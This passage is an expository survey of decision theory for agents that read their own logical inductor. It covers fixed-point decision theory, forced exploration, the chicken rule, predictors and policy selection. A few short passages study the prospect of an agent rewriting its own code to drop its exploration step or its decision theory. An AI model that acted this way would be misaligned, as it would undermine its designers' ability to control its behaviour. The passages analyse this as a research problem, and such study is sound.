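The paradox-resistance theorem applies to this program. It generalises the earlier result about the sentence χ, which is true only if its own price is below 50 cents. For any fixed rational p strictly between 0 and 1, if arithmetic proves that χ_n is true exactly when P_n(χ_n) < p, then P_n(χ_n) tends to p. The sentence "D_n = 10" has this form with p = 1/2, so its price tends to 50 cents.

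Garrabrant and colleagues explain the theorem by imagining a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you become doubtful, it becomes true. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%. For an inductor, the last digits of the price determine which side of 80 cents it falls on. Any efficient observer must see an 80% chance that the price will be just below 80 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit. This is consistent with the introspection theorem, since the price is within the margin that theorem leaves open. After day n, anyone with enough computing power to calculate the price precisely can see which side it fell on.

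So the machine needn't be wrong and Bob needn't give in if the machine can answer with a probability, though he would still defeat a machine that had to name one action. For comparing options, D_n has an advantage over the agent that maximises its conditional estimates, because neither action's price goes to 0 and a trader who misjudges the utility of either action will lose money on it. But D_n achieves this by ignoring utility, and it keeps returning to the worse action however bad that action is.

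### Forecasts that make themselves true

Reversing the inequality gives an agent that does whatever its inductor rates as more likely:

C_n = 10 if P_n("C_n = 10") ≥ 1/2, and C_n = 5 otherwise.

The agent takes 10 if the price is near a dollar and 5 if it is near 0, so the price is accurate in both cases. The paradox-resistance theorem doesn't apply to this agent, but the introspection theorem narrows the possibilities. If the price is clearly above one-half, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the price is at least one-half. That statement is equivalent to "C_n = 10", so the price must be near a dollar. By the same reasoning, a price clearly below one-half must be near 0. The only other possibility is a price that stays very close to one-half, which is unstable because a small change in either direction would drive it further away.

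The logical induction criterion allows either of these prices. Garrabrant's method of giving one trader most of the money works here too. The rich trader could buy "C_n = 10" until it cost nearly a dollar, or sell it until it cost almost nothing, and the agent's action would make the trader's bet correct in either case. In the five-and-ten problem, the market refunded the trader's false contracts, but here every bet on the action settles and every forecast is accurate. Even with the same traders, the algorithm can accept either price on the same day, because a trading firm cannot profit by buying at a dollar or selling at zero. The published price may then depend only on the order in which the algorithm's search tries them.

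The criterion also ignores utility. If taking 10 yields utility 1 and taking 5 yields 0.01, C_n gets a hundred times as much utility with one inductor as with another, although both forecast its action equally well.

### Selecting a forecast for its utility

*FixDT* (Demski, 2023) describes "fixed-point decision theory", which uses this freedom. The agent starts with a function b instead of a single probability distribution. For each distribution p that the agent might believe, b(p) describes what would happen if it believed p. The agent may settle only on a fixed point, a p for which b(p) = p, since believing any other p would make p inaccurate. It selects the fixed point with the highest expected utility. If b is continuous and the space of distributions is compact, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists. If the agent's beliefs make no difference to the world,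 b always returns the same distribution, so there is only one fixed point.

In a comment on the post, Kollin pointed out that the philosopher Hilary Greaves had examined such cases in 2013, though only for what they imply about rational belief. In one of them, a person's chance of leaping across a chasm equals her confidence that she will make it. Every level of confidence is a fixed point, and if she wants to reach the other side, under FixDT she should be certain that she will.

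Demski applies the idea to actions in general. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to run if the robot assigns a probability of at least one-half to the motor running. The sentence "The motor runs" then behaves like "C_n = 10", and selecting the better fixed point amounts to deciding whether to run the motor. The designer doesn't have to supply a list of actions, because an action is a part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities. Two such agents that believe their cooperation is linked can both select a fixed point at which they probably cooperate.

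Something similar could work for a logical inductor. Each day the algorithm could search for several acceptable price tables and publish the one with the highest expected utility. The limit on the trading firm's gains holds for any acceptable table, so the result would still be a logical inductor. But this rule would also favour tables that merely overestimate the utility, at least until well-funded traders sold against them.

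Demski doubts, however, that an agent could learn which fixed points exist, because it observes only what happens and not what would have happened if it had assigned other probabilities. His example can be adapted to the motor. Hypothesis b₁ describes the wiring correctly, while under b₂ the true probability is always half the probability the agent assigns. The agent gives b₁ weight w and b₂ weight 1 − w, and uses the weighted average of their probabilities.

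At p = 0 both hypotheses return 0. The motor stays off, as both predicted, so the agent has no reason to take weight away from b₂. For p of one-half or more, the average is w + (1 − w)p/2, which equals p only at p = 2w/(1 + w). That value is at least one-half only if w is at least one-third. So if b₂ has more than two-thirds of the weight, the agent's only fixed point is the one with the motor off, and nothing it observes there will correct it. With less weight on b₂, the agent could select the other fixed point, see the motor run every time and reduce b₂'s weight. Demski notes that this closely resembles the problem of untaken actions.

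Some fixed points are harder to learn than others. Demski calls a fixed point attractive if the world responds to a nearby probability by moving closer to the point, and repulsive if it moves further away. The motor's fixed points at 0 and 1 are attractive. If the engineer smooths the switch into a steep but continuous response, one-half becomes a repulsive fixed point. Experience tends to favour hypotheses that push towards an attractive point over those that push towards a repulsive one, so an agent could plausibly learn the attractive points.

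However, the best fixed point may be a repulsive one. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs. The number of runs each week follows the forecast but exceeds it by about 5%, so honest reporters keep raising their figures, and the runs increase. The network could tell them to cut every forecast by 10%, but the figures would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back. A robot's designer has more control and could build motors that bias the agent's probabilities towards success before acting on them. Taken far enough, this approach makes the motor the decision-maker and brings back ordinary decision theory. Demski offers these points as reasons for pessimism about FixDT, not as proof that it cannot work. They seem less serious for a robot's own motors, which an engineer can design to have attractive fixed points, than for the rest of the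 world.

### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Some philosophers would object to FixDT at an earlier step, because they think an agent should not assign probabilities to its options while it is deliberating. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues for this with a bet. Suppose someone can take 5 or 10 and prefers 10. She is offered a bet that pays a dollar if she takes 10. If she buys it for 99 cents and takes 10, she gains a cent, so the bet is worth buying at any price below a dollar. If her probability is the price at which she finds the bet fair, she must be certain that she will take 10.

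Levi also holds that an action is an option for a person only if she regards it as a serious possibility that she will do it, so taking 5 is not an option for her. The same reasoning removes every inferior action, so a principle that tells people to choose the best option would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this by denying that she should have betting probabilities for her options while she deliberates. He doesn't claim that such probabilities are incoherent. She could have probabilities that play no part in her bets, but he calls those a "useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation.

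In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) objected that being willing to buy the bet and take 10 together doesn't show that she would buy the bet on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts whether she will swerve. Levi replied that someone who is choosing the action and the bet together can't have that doubt. If she does doubt what she will do, she is betting on her behaviour as a spectator would, and is not deliberating about it.

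*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) gives these probabilities a role in deliberation. Joyce discusses a case from the philosopher Andy Egan in which a person considers shooting a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. A certain brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot, but also ensures that they miss. Of people with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. She is initially 30% confident that she has the lesion, so on the causal method shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. But at that stage her probability of shooting is only 28%. If she became certain that she would shoot, her probability of having the lesion would rise to 75%, and shooting would be worth −5.

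Joyce concludes that the agent should not act on an estimate until she has taken into account what it indicates about her own behaviour. Her deliberation reaches equilibrium when she is 50% confident that she has the lesion and both acts are worth 0. On the version of the calculation that Joyce prefers, her probability of shooting is then 40%. He interprets this figure as the strength of her inclination to shoot, and no longer as a plain prediction. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce had gone further and argued that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, because those beliefs are so closely tied to what causes the actions.

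In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the betting argument, the argument that principles of choice would become vacuous, and several others. He also suggests theoretical uses for probabilities over one's own options. Vavova reports that he also thinks Levi's thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory. Liu and Price defend the thesis against him as a case of "transparency", the idea that a person who asks herself whether she will do something normally answers by considering whether to do it.

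Only some of Levi's premises hold for an agent that reads its own inductor. The agent's choices take effect, since its action is the output of its program, and its probabilities are betting prices by definition. But the traders who set those prices usually cannot choose the action. A trader holding shares in "A_n = 10" is in the position of Levi's spectator, so it has no reason to pay up to a dollar for them. The exception is a trader rich enough to push the price of "C_n = 10" past 50 cents. By buying the shares it makes them pay out, so it chooses the bet and the action together, as in Levi's argument.

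Introspection still brings the inductor close to Levi's conclusion in a different way, by driving the price of the chosen action towards a dollar. The agent's rule isn't vacuous, because Levi allows that an action with very low or even zero probability can remain a serious possibility, and the program's output still depends on which of the two estimates is higher. The probabilities are also useful to this agent, which divides by them to get its conditional estimates.

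Joyce's freedom to believe what one wants applies to C_n, because either forecast about it would come true, but not to D_n. Conditions like his for acting on an estimate also wouldn't help the agent that is stuck taking 5. Its deliberation is already in equilibrium, because reflecting on its estimates doesn't change them and the agent is nearly certain that it will take the action with the higher estimate.

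## Forced exploration and where it misleads

The rich trader in the five-and-ten problem keeps its money only because the agent never takes 10. The most direct repair is to make the agent take every action now and then, whatever its estimates are. Garrabrant does this by putting two new lines at the start of the agent's program. Let ε be a small fixed number, such as 0.01. On day n, the program works through these lines in order and stops at the first that applies:

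1. If P_n("A_n = 5") < ε, take 5.
2. If P_n("A_n = 10") < ε, take 10.
3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take 5.
4. Otherwise, take 10.

Lines 3 and 4 are the old rule. Lines 1 and 2 ignore utility and take an action just because the inductor gives it a low probability. This is usually called ε-exploration.

### How exploration ruins the rich trader

Suppose the rich trader's trades make the estimates favour 5 every day. If "A_n = 10" costs less than a cent, line 2 applies, the agent takes 10 and each share pays a dollar, so traders buy shares and push the price up. If the price is above a cent, the agent goes on to line 3 and takes 5, so the shares are worthless and traders sell. The price ends up very close to one cent, much as paradox resistance would suggest, and its last digits decide which action the agent takes. No efficient trader can predict those digits, so although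 the program is deterministic, the agent seems to such a trader to take 10 at random on about one day in a hundred.

On those days, the conditional contracts on taking 10 settle. If the rich trader sold them at 1 cent, it loses 99 cents on each. It could sell at a higher price, since it only has to keep the estimate for 10 below the 0.5 that taking 5 brings, but at 49 cents it still loses 51 cents per contract. With 1,000 dollars and one contract sold each day, it would run out of money after about 2,000 explorations, or roughly 200,000 days. It would probably run out sooner, because the traders who buy from it grow richer and it must sell them more contracts to hold the price down.

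Exploration also limits how much small pricing errors can distort the estimates. If no action's price falls much below a cent, an error of a hundredth of a cent moves a conditional probability by about one percentage point at most, compared with 10 points in the earlier example. Exploration helps too in the harder cases Eisenstat had in mind, where the agent can't prove what an action leads to, because it keeps giving the agent examples to generalise from.

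Garrabrant concludes that the agent converges to taking 10 on all but a proportion ε of the days. The exact guarantee is a little weaker, namely that the *lower density* of the days on which it takes 5 is at most ε. The lower density is the lowest level that the fraction of days so far on which the agent took 5 keeps returning to, however late one looks. So the fraction must repeatedly come back to ε, or as close to it as one likes, but the guarantee allows long stretches in which it is higher and sets no deadline. If the fraction did settle at exactly 1%, the agent's average utility would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

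### The chicken rule

Proof-based agents have a similar repair. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent built on an idea that he and Vladimir Nesov had worked out. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, was meant for situations that depend on which action the agent's algorithm outputs, and not only on what the agent causes.) The agent has an oracle that tells it whether a statement has a proof. It proceeds in three steps:

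1. If there is a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. For every action, it finds a utility u for which there is a proof of "if the agent does this, the utility is u".
3. It takes the action with the highest u.

The first step is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev illustrates it with Newcomb's problem. The problem's source code puts a million in the second box if the agent's program outputs "one box", so there is a proof that taking one box brings a million. If there were also a proof that it brings 42, the two together would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take one box, so the proof system would have proved something false. As long as the system proves only truths, the spurious proof can't exist, and the agent takes one box.

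So this agent never has to carry out its threat, whereas the inductor-based agent has to keep carrying out its threat forever, because a price slightly below ε is not a proof and the agent can act against it without contradiction.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that one simple class of agents needs something like the chicken rule. These agents test the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order and record the first one for which they find a proof. If arithmetic proves that the agent won't take some action, every claim about that action's utility has a proof, so the agent records whichever utility it tests first. Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search guarantees the best action when the agent's designer doesn't know the payoffs in advance. For every action, that search starts with the highest possible utility or with a symbol that ranks above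 all utilities. Any action the agent could prove it won't take would then receive the top ranking, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe a search of this kind, which runs from the best outcome to the worst.

The rich trader escapes the inductor's convention for zero prices by keeping the price slightly above 0. Benson-Tilsen anticipated this kind of difficulty in a framework for probabilities over logical statements that predates logical inductors. He noted that a rule of taking any action whose probability is 0 might only force the probabilities to be infinitesimal. Garrabrant's program avoids this problem by using a threshold above 0.

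Benson-Tilsen had reservations about the chicken rule. It seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he thought it unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its source code. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Someone with its brain scans might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would have to picture 10 as well, which contradicts the scans, so any claim about the utility of choosing 10 would follow. This objection doesn't work against an agent with an oracle, because the same facts prove that the agent won't choose 10, and the chicken rule then applies. It may work against an agent with a limited search, which could find the spurious proof without ever completing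 the proof about its own choice.

### What exploring costs

Taking 5 instead of 10 on one day in a hundred is a small loss, but Garrabrant warns that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) gives examples of actions nobody should explore, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when already close to the ground. An agent that explores a fatal action with 1% probability each day has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 days.

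The formal setting hides this problem, because each day has its own separate utility and nothing the agent does on one day can spoil the next. *Musings on Exploration* recommends borrowing a feature of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and maximises its total expected reward. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action only if it expects the information to be worth the reward it might give up, so it avoids actions that it considers likely to be irreversible. But this caution can leave it in much the same position as the agent facing the rich trader. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that if AIXI's starting assumptions give enough weight to a world in which any departure from a fixed list of actions leads to hell, it will follow the list for ever and never find out that it was wrong. For such cases, the post suggests that the agent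 hand the decision to a human when it suspects a trap, at least early on.

A commenter on the post replied that what counts as a trap depends on how we divide up our uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If these probabilities describe chance events within a single world, A is the better choice. If they describe our ignorance about which of several deterministic worlds we are in, A is a trap in some of them. The commenter concluded that we can reasonably ask an agent to do as well as its beliefs allow, but not to avoid every trap.

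Another reply was that other agents do most of the exploring. In Garrabrant's set-up, each day's agent uses an inductor that has run for longer than the previous day's, so it learns mostly from what happened to simpler agents. A sufficiently large mind could simulate a slightly smaller one facing the same choice. Any particular agent would then have only a small chance of exploring something fatal, but a response to this comment pointed out that this doesn't reduce the amount of exploration over all time.

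People also disagree about whether an agent would keep exploring. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent would remove its exploration step once it could modify itself, because exploring risks catastrophe. A commenter doubted this, because an agent that understood why it needed exploration to judge its options would have a reason to keep exploring.

### Exploring ever more rarely

If exploring reduces utility each time, the agent should do less of it as it learns. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, works out how little exploration is enough. The agent has to explore infinitely often, or a sufficiently wealthy trader could pay for its false contracts and still have money left. But the probability of exploring on day n has to tend to 0, or the agent never gets closer to acting optimally.

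An exploration probability of 2^−n on day n falls too fast. The expected number of explorations over all time is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and a rich trader can afford the losses. A probability of 1/n also tends to 0, but its sum grows without limit, so any fixed fortune eventually runs out. The growth is slow, with only about 14 explorations expected in the first million days.

Forced exploration works against a trader who lies every day. A more selective trader can still survive if the important decisions fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If it lies only on those days, it faces exploration with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so its expected losses are finite again.

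So the agent has to explore infinitely often within every set of days that a trader might pick out. Only efficient traders take part in the market, which means that only efficiently computable sets matter, and a program can assign each such infinite set X a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. The agent then explores on day n with probability

Σ_X p(X) · X_n,

where X_n is 1/k if day n is the kth day in X, and 0 if it is not in X. Within any one set, the probabilities are at least p(X), p(X)/2, p(X)/3 and so on, so their sum has no limit. The overall probability still tends to 0, because a finite number of sets carry nearly all the weight and each of their contributions shrinks.

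The guarantee can take effect extremely slowly. If the powers of 2 have a weight of one in a thousand, that set alone contributes one expected exploration only after about 10^434 powers of 2. The scheme also doesn't help with irreversible actions. If an agent explores a fatal action with probability 1/n on each day n from day 2 onward, its chance of having avoided the action through day n is 1/n, which tends to 0. With probabilities of 2^−n from day 1, it would have about a 29% chance of avoiding the action forever, but that rate of exploration is too low to ruin the rich trader.

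*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) identified a gap in the obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often. In that proof, a trader sells shares in "the agent explores on day n" for about 1/n of a dollar each. If the agent stopped exploring, the trader's profits would grow without bound, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and the trader would exploit the market, which the logical induction criterion forbids.

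The trouble comes when the market takes a long time to learn whether the agent explored. After 1,000 days without any results, the trader has collected about 7.50 dollars, but in some worlds that are still possible it owes a dollar on every share, or 1,000 dollars in all. Its possible debt grows without limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market. Suppose it limits its debt by waiting for each result before selling again. If the result for day n arrives on day 2n, it can sell on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, for a total income of 2 dollars. With a fixed ε the delay wouldn't matter, since a trader that earns a cent on each sale can earn an unlimited total however long it waits between sales.

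A later update to the post withdrew most of the worry. The proof works as long as some efficiently computable sequence of days has good feedback, meaning that the result for each day arrives before the next day in the sequence. Such a sequence is one of the sets X in the scheme above, so a trader that sells only on those days collects at least about p(X)/k for the kth sale, and its total income grows without limit. The post conjectures, without proof, that the agent explores infinitely often even without good feedback.

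### A predictor no stronger than the agent

Garrabrant argues that an agent can still learn the wrong thing from exploration even when there are no traps and exploring loses almost no utility. An exploring agent can take an action either because the action has the highest estimate or because the exploration lines forced it. The program's running time may differ between the two cases. More importantly, other reasoners may be able to predict the action in only one of them.

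His example keeps the same program and changes the utility to

U_n = (A_n + 100·P_n("A_n = 5")) / 1000.

The agent gets a little more for taking 10, and much more if its inductor assigns a high probability to its taking 5. This is essentially Newcomb's problem, with taking 5 corresponding to taking one box. The predictor is the agent's own inductor, so it has exactly the same information as the agent. If the agent almost always takes 5, the price of "A_n = 5" is close to a dollar and the utility is about (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105. If it almost always takes 10, the price is close to 0 and the utility is about 0.010.

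On a given day, however, the price is just a number, and it is the same whichever action the agent goes on to take.

| Price of "A_n = 5" | Utility of taking 5 | Utility of taking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Suppose that ε is 0.01 and the agent starts out taking 5 on 99% of days. When it explores, it takes 10, which the inductor did not predict, and gets 0.109 instead of the usual 0.104. Traders who bet on this make money, the estimate for 10 rises above the estimate for 5, and the agent switches to 10. The inductor soon learns the new habit, and the price of "A_n = 5" falls to 0.01. The agent now gets 0.011 on most days and only 0.006 on the rare days when it explores by taking 5. Since 10 still does better than 5 in its experience, the agent keeps taking 10 and gets about a tenth of its former utility.

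The agent's past results do not lead it back to taking 5, even though it was better off in the first phase. Suppose each phase lasted 1,000 days. Over the whole period, utility averaged 0.103 on days when the agent took 5 and 0.012 on days when it took 10. An agent that simply compared these averages would go back to taking 5 and do well, but a market that priced its contracts this way would lose money. On a day when "A_n = 5" costs 99 cents, a contract on the utility of taking 10 pays 0.109, so a trader could profit by buying it at 0.012. The logical induction criterion requires the inductor to take its own current prices into account, and once it does, 10 looks better by 0.005 every time.

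The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues leads to the same result more directly. On late days, the inductor is nearly certain of the current price of "A_n = 5", to within a tiny margin. Conditioning on the agent taking 5, or on it taking 10, can barely change that belief, provided that neither action has a tiny probability. Exploration ensures this by keeping both prices near ε or above. It therefore gives the agent accurate conditional estimates, which lead it to the worse habit.

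The agent might even have done better without exploration. The rich trader could hold the estimate for 10 near 0, as in the original five-and-ten problem. The agent would then take 5 every day, the inductor would come to expect it, and the agent would collect about 0.105 a day because of a false estimate it never tested.

Garrabrant points out that a much more powerful predictor could foresee when the agent will explore, so exploring 5 would be rewarded and exploring 10 punished. (He writes that the agent would then converge to 10, but this must be a slip, since its experience would favour 5.) The predictor wouldn't have to be perfect. Taking 5 loses the agent 0.005 and each percentage point on the forecast adds 0.001, so 5 is the better choice if the forecast for 5 is more than 5 points higher on days when the agent takes it.

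### An opponent that imitates the agent

Garrabrant makes the same argument about a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other player has similar power and tries to imitate the agent. As a numerical example, suppose the payoffs are the same as for the two identical programs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0). Suppose also that the opponent cooperates with probability p, the current price of "the agent cooperates".

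If the agent starts out cooperating and explores 1% of the time, p is 0.99. Cooperating gives it 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 on average. When exploration makes the agent defect, the opponent hasn't predicted this and still cooperates 99% of the time, so the agent averages 3 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 = 2.98. The agent therefore learns to defect. As it defects more, the opponent learns to expect this and p falls to 0.01. Cooperating then gives the agent 0.02 and defecting gives it 1.02, so it has no reason to return to cooperating, even though each player now gets about 1 instead of nearly 2.

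Whatever p is, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, as in the causal calculation for two identical programs. The agent is using the evidential method, but in its data the opponent's move on any given day is independent of the agent's. The opponent imitates the agent and, over a long enough period, matches its habits very closely, but it can't match an action it had no way to predict.

### What surprise leaves out

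*Predictable Exploration* (2017) describes the general problem. Exploration shows the agent what happens if it takes an action unpredictably, but the agent often needs to know what would happen if it took the action predictably. A shopkeeper deciding whether to close on Mondays could face the same problem. If she closes on a few random Mondays without telling anyone, she loses the whole day's sales each time. If she closed every Monday, her customers would learn to come on Tuesday. Her experiment correctly measures the cost of closing by surprise, but she may use that result to decide never to close.

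Exploration solves five-and-ten because the bill is worth the same whether or not anyone expected the agent to take it. Exploration fails when part of the agent's utility depends on what others expect it to do, as in most dealings with other agents that can model it. The proposal in the title, to explore in a way that others can predict, has its own difficulties.

A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* described exploration and the chicken rule as ways of cutting every logical link they can between the agent's action and the rest of the world. The agent then treats anything still correlated with its action as an effect of that action. These methods sometimes cut links that the agent would be better off keeping, such as a partner's ability to work out that it will cooperate. In other situations an agent should want to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match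 and the other if they differ, so a player whose opponent can predict her will lose. The commenter wanted an agent that would choose which links to keep, but saw no way for it to learn what each choice would lead to without first acting unpredictably.

The chicken rule misleads less in this way. Slepnev's agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, while the exploring inductor-based agent takes the equivalent of two. The proof-based agent doesn't act on its rule; it only has to be unable to prove what it will do. When it supposes that its program outputs "one box", the source code of the problem implies that the predictor predicted one box. The inductor-based agent has to learn from real explorations, which the predictor failed to predict.

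### Whether taking 10 is a mistake

A causal decision theorist would say that the agent has made no mistake in Garrabrant's problem. By the time it acts, the price of "A_n = 5" is settled, and taking 10 adds 0.005 whatever the price is. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it is stronger here because the agent can read the price in its own inductor's table, instead of having to imagine a friend who has looked inside the blue box. An evidential decision theorist would also take 10, because once she has seen the contents of the box, she no longer treats her choice as evidence about them.

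The natural objection is that a program that outputs 5 every day without consulting any estimates would earn about 0.105 a day, roughly ten times as much. A causal decision theorist can agree that this is the better program to write, because the choice of program comes before the prices and affects them. But she denies that an agent already looking at the day's price has any reason to take 5. This is the old dispute about Newcomb's problem, and exploration can't settle it.

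But she can't accept the exploring agent as an example of her own theory either. If a stronger predictor foresees the explorations, its forecast is still fixed before the agent acts, so she would still take 10, but the agent would learn to take 5. The agent's choice depends on whether the predictor can foresee its explorations, which is not a reason for either choice under either theory.

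## Choosing a policy from an earlier stage of the inductor

If a predictor is strong enough to foresee its explorations, the exploring agent learns to take 5 and collects the large reward. The second obstacle in Garrabrant's post arises even with such a predictor. He gives the agent one fact that the predictor lacks, a bit b_n that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit by day n. The predictor has its own logical inductor, with prices Q_n, which is far more powerful than the agent's but learns the bits much later. The utility is

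U_n = (A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n("A_n = 5" | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

Taking 10 is still worth 0.005 more than taking 5. The large reward is available only if b_n = 1, and its size depends on the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking 5 when b_n = 0. Garrabrant stipulates that the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if given either value of the bit. The agent then has four possible policies, each of which fixes an action for each value of the bit.

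| Policy | Utility if b_n = 0 | Utility if b_n = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 if b_n = 0 and 10 if b_n = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 if b_n = 0 and 5 if b_n = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that knows the bit and compares its two actions ends up always taking 10. If b_n = 0, the formula multiplies the large reward by 0, so 10 is better by the extra 0.005. If b_n = 1, the large reward depends on what the agent would have done with the other bit, which its present action doesn't change, so 10 is again better by 0.005. Exploration doesn't help, because an exploratory 5 on a day when b_n = 1 is not the choice the predictor is forecasting.

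The agent would do better if it never learned the bit. It would then expect 0.005 + 0.050 = 0.055 from taking 5 and 0.010 from taking 10, so it would take 5. The agent loses most of its utility by learning the bit, even though the best policy uses the bit.

Garrabrant thinks this kind of problem is common, even if the example looks contrived. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, even though this does her some social harm, so that her refusal reveals nothing when she does have a secret. He says poker is all about this, since a player who bets only on strong hands soon finds that nobody bets against her.

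Garrabrant is more worried that the agent would rewrite its own code to stop using its decision theory if it could. Before it learns the bit, it can foresee that it will take 10 either way, and it would rather be a program that takes 5 when b_n = 0. Some philosophers would not call this inconsistent. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) pointed out that under "sophisticated choice", the standard theory of choice over time, an agent predicts its later choices and plans around them, so it never abandons a plan. Another commenter replied that such an agent would still rewrite itself if it could, which is the failure Garrabrant is worried about.

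### Why an inductor has no prior to return to

A Bayesian agent can solve the hidden-bit problem by choosing updatelessly. It evaluates the four policies with the probabilities it had before it saw the bit, picks the third, and follows it whatever the bit turns out to be. Soares and Fallenstein had already named policy selection as one of two recent insights that suggested directions for research in decision theory.

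This works because a Bayesian's prior gives a probability to every outcome under every policy from the start, and those probabilities already reflect all the logical consequences. Learning only rules out possibilities, so the agent can go back to the prior at any time and use it to choose a policy.

A logical inductor's early prices are not a prior in this sense. Conditioning the day-10 table on the theorems that arrived between day 10 and day 900 does not produce the day-900 table, because in that time new traders have joined the market, traders have gained and lost money, and they have run longer computations. The day-10 table may not even price the relevant sentences, and no theorem about logical inductors guarantees that its prices are accurate.

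*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) describes the difficulty as that of a weak agent directing a stronger one. An agent that is uncertain only about what it will observe never becomes cleverer, so it can write down a simple table of responses at the start for its later selves to follow. An agent that is also uncertain about logic becomes cleverer over time. Its early self cannot list a response to every mathematical fact it might discover, so it has to choose a complicated program for its later self to run, without fully understanding what that program will do.

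### Two stages of the same inductor

The closest thing an inductor has to a prior is its price table from an earlier day. *Predictable Exploration* arrived at the idea of using one while looking for a way to explore that other agents could foresee. If the shopkeeper wanted to know what regular Monday closing would cost her, she could announce it and try it for a few months. An agent that explores predictably does something similar, but this has two problems. If the agent's inductor can predict the exploration, the prices of the other actions fall towards 0 and the estimates conditional on them become unreliable again. And in a Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect.

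To address the second problem, the post has the agent explore policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator), an opponent who cooperates with probability q against NicerBot gets about 1 + q. An opponent who can foresee that the agent will play NicerBot therefore does best by always cooperating.

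To solve the first problem, the agent chooses its policy using an earlier market. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) gives the full procedure. Let f(n) be a day much earlier than n, such as log n.

1. Run the inductor to day m = f(n).
2. For each policy p on a list, look up the expected utility on day m given that the agent uses p. Choose the policy with the highest figure, except on exploration days, when the choice is random.
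3. Run the inductor on to day n and give its prices to the chosen policy, which returns an action.

If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, the prices of day 20 select the policy for every day from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The market on day 20 may not yet trade sentences that mention one of these days by number. The estimates in step 2 therefore concern an unspecified day x for which f(x) = m. In symbols, the procedure chooses the p that maximises

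E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and the agent uses p on day x).

Traders on day m cannot predict the exploration in step 2, so the conditional estimates remain reliable, as before. But anyone who can compute well beyond day m can work out which policy the agent explored. The agent therefore learns what happens when others know its policy in advance, which it could not learn from ordinary exploration.

An inductor's prices favour its later estimates over its present ones, and the procedure is consistent with this because the policy acts on the later prices. In the hidden-bit problem, b_n is still unsettled in the market on day m, and the price of "b_n = 1" is about 50 cents. The market's estimates for the four policies should approach the averages in the table, so the procedure chooses the third. On day n, that policy gets the bit from the new prices and takes 5 or 10 accordingly.

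The list of policies has to grow, or it might never include the best one. If it grows too fast, most of the policies on it may have inaccurate estimates, and the market will usually overrate the policy with the highest estimate. A trader could profit by betting that all the policies near the top are overrated, but only if it has time to find them. Demski expects that growing the list slowly enough would avoid the problem, though he does not work out the details.

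*An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) explains why an agent can't use the early market only to explore and leave the later market to compare the actions. The later market's prices already reflect whether the agent explored, so they again give almost no probability to the actions that the agent doesn't take. The post replaces the inductor with an ordinary Bayesian update to simplify the problem. An agent in that setting can keep the early probabilities and ignore what it observes later, but the post describes the results as only "okay but not great". Demski's procedure discards less information, since it ignores the later information only when choosing the policy.

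### A predictor weaker than the agent

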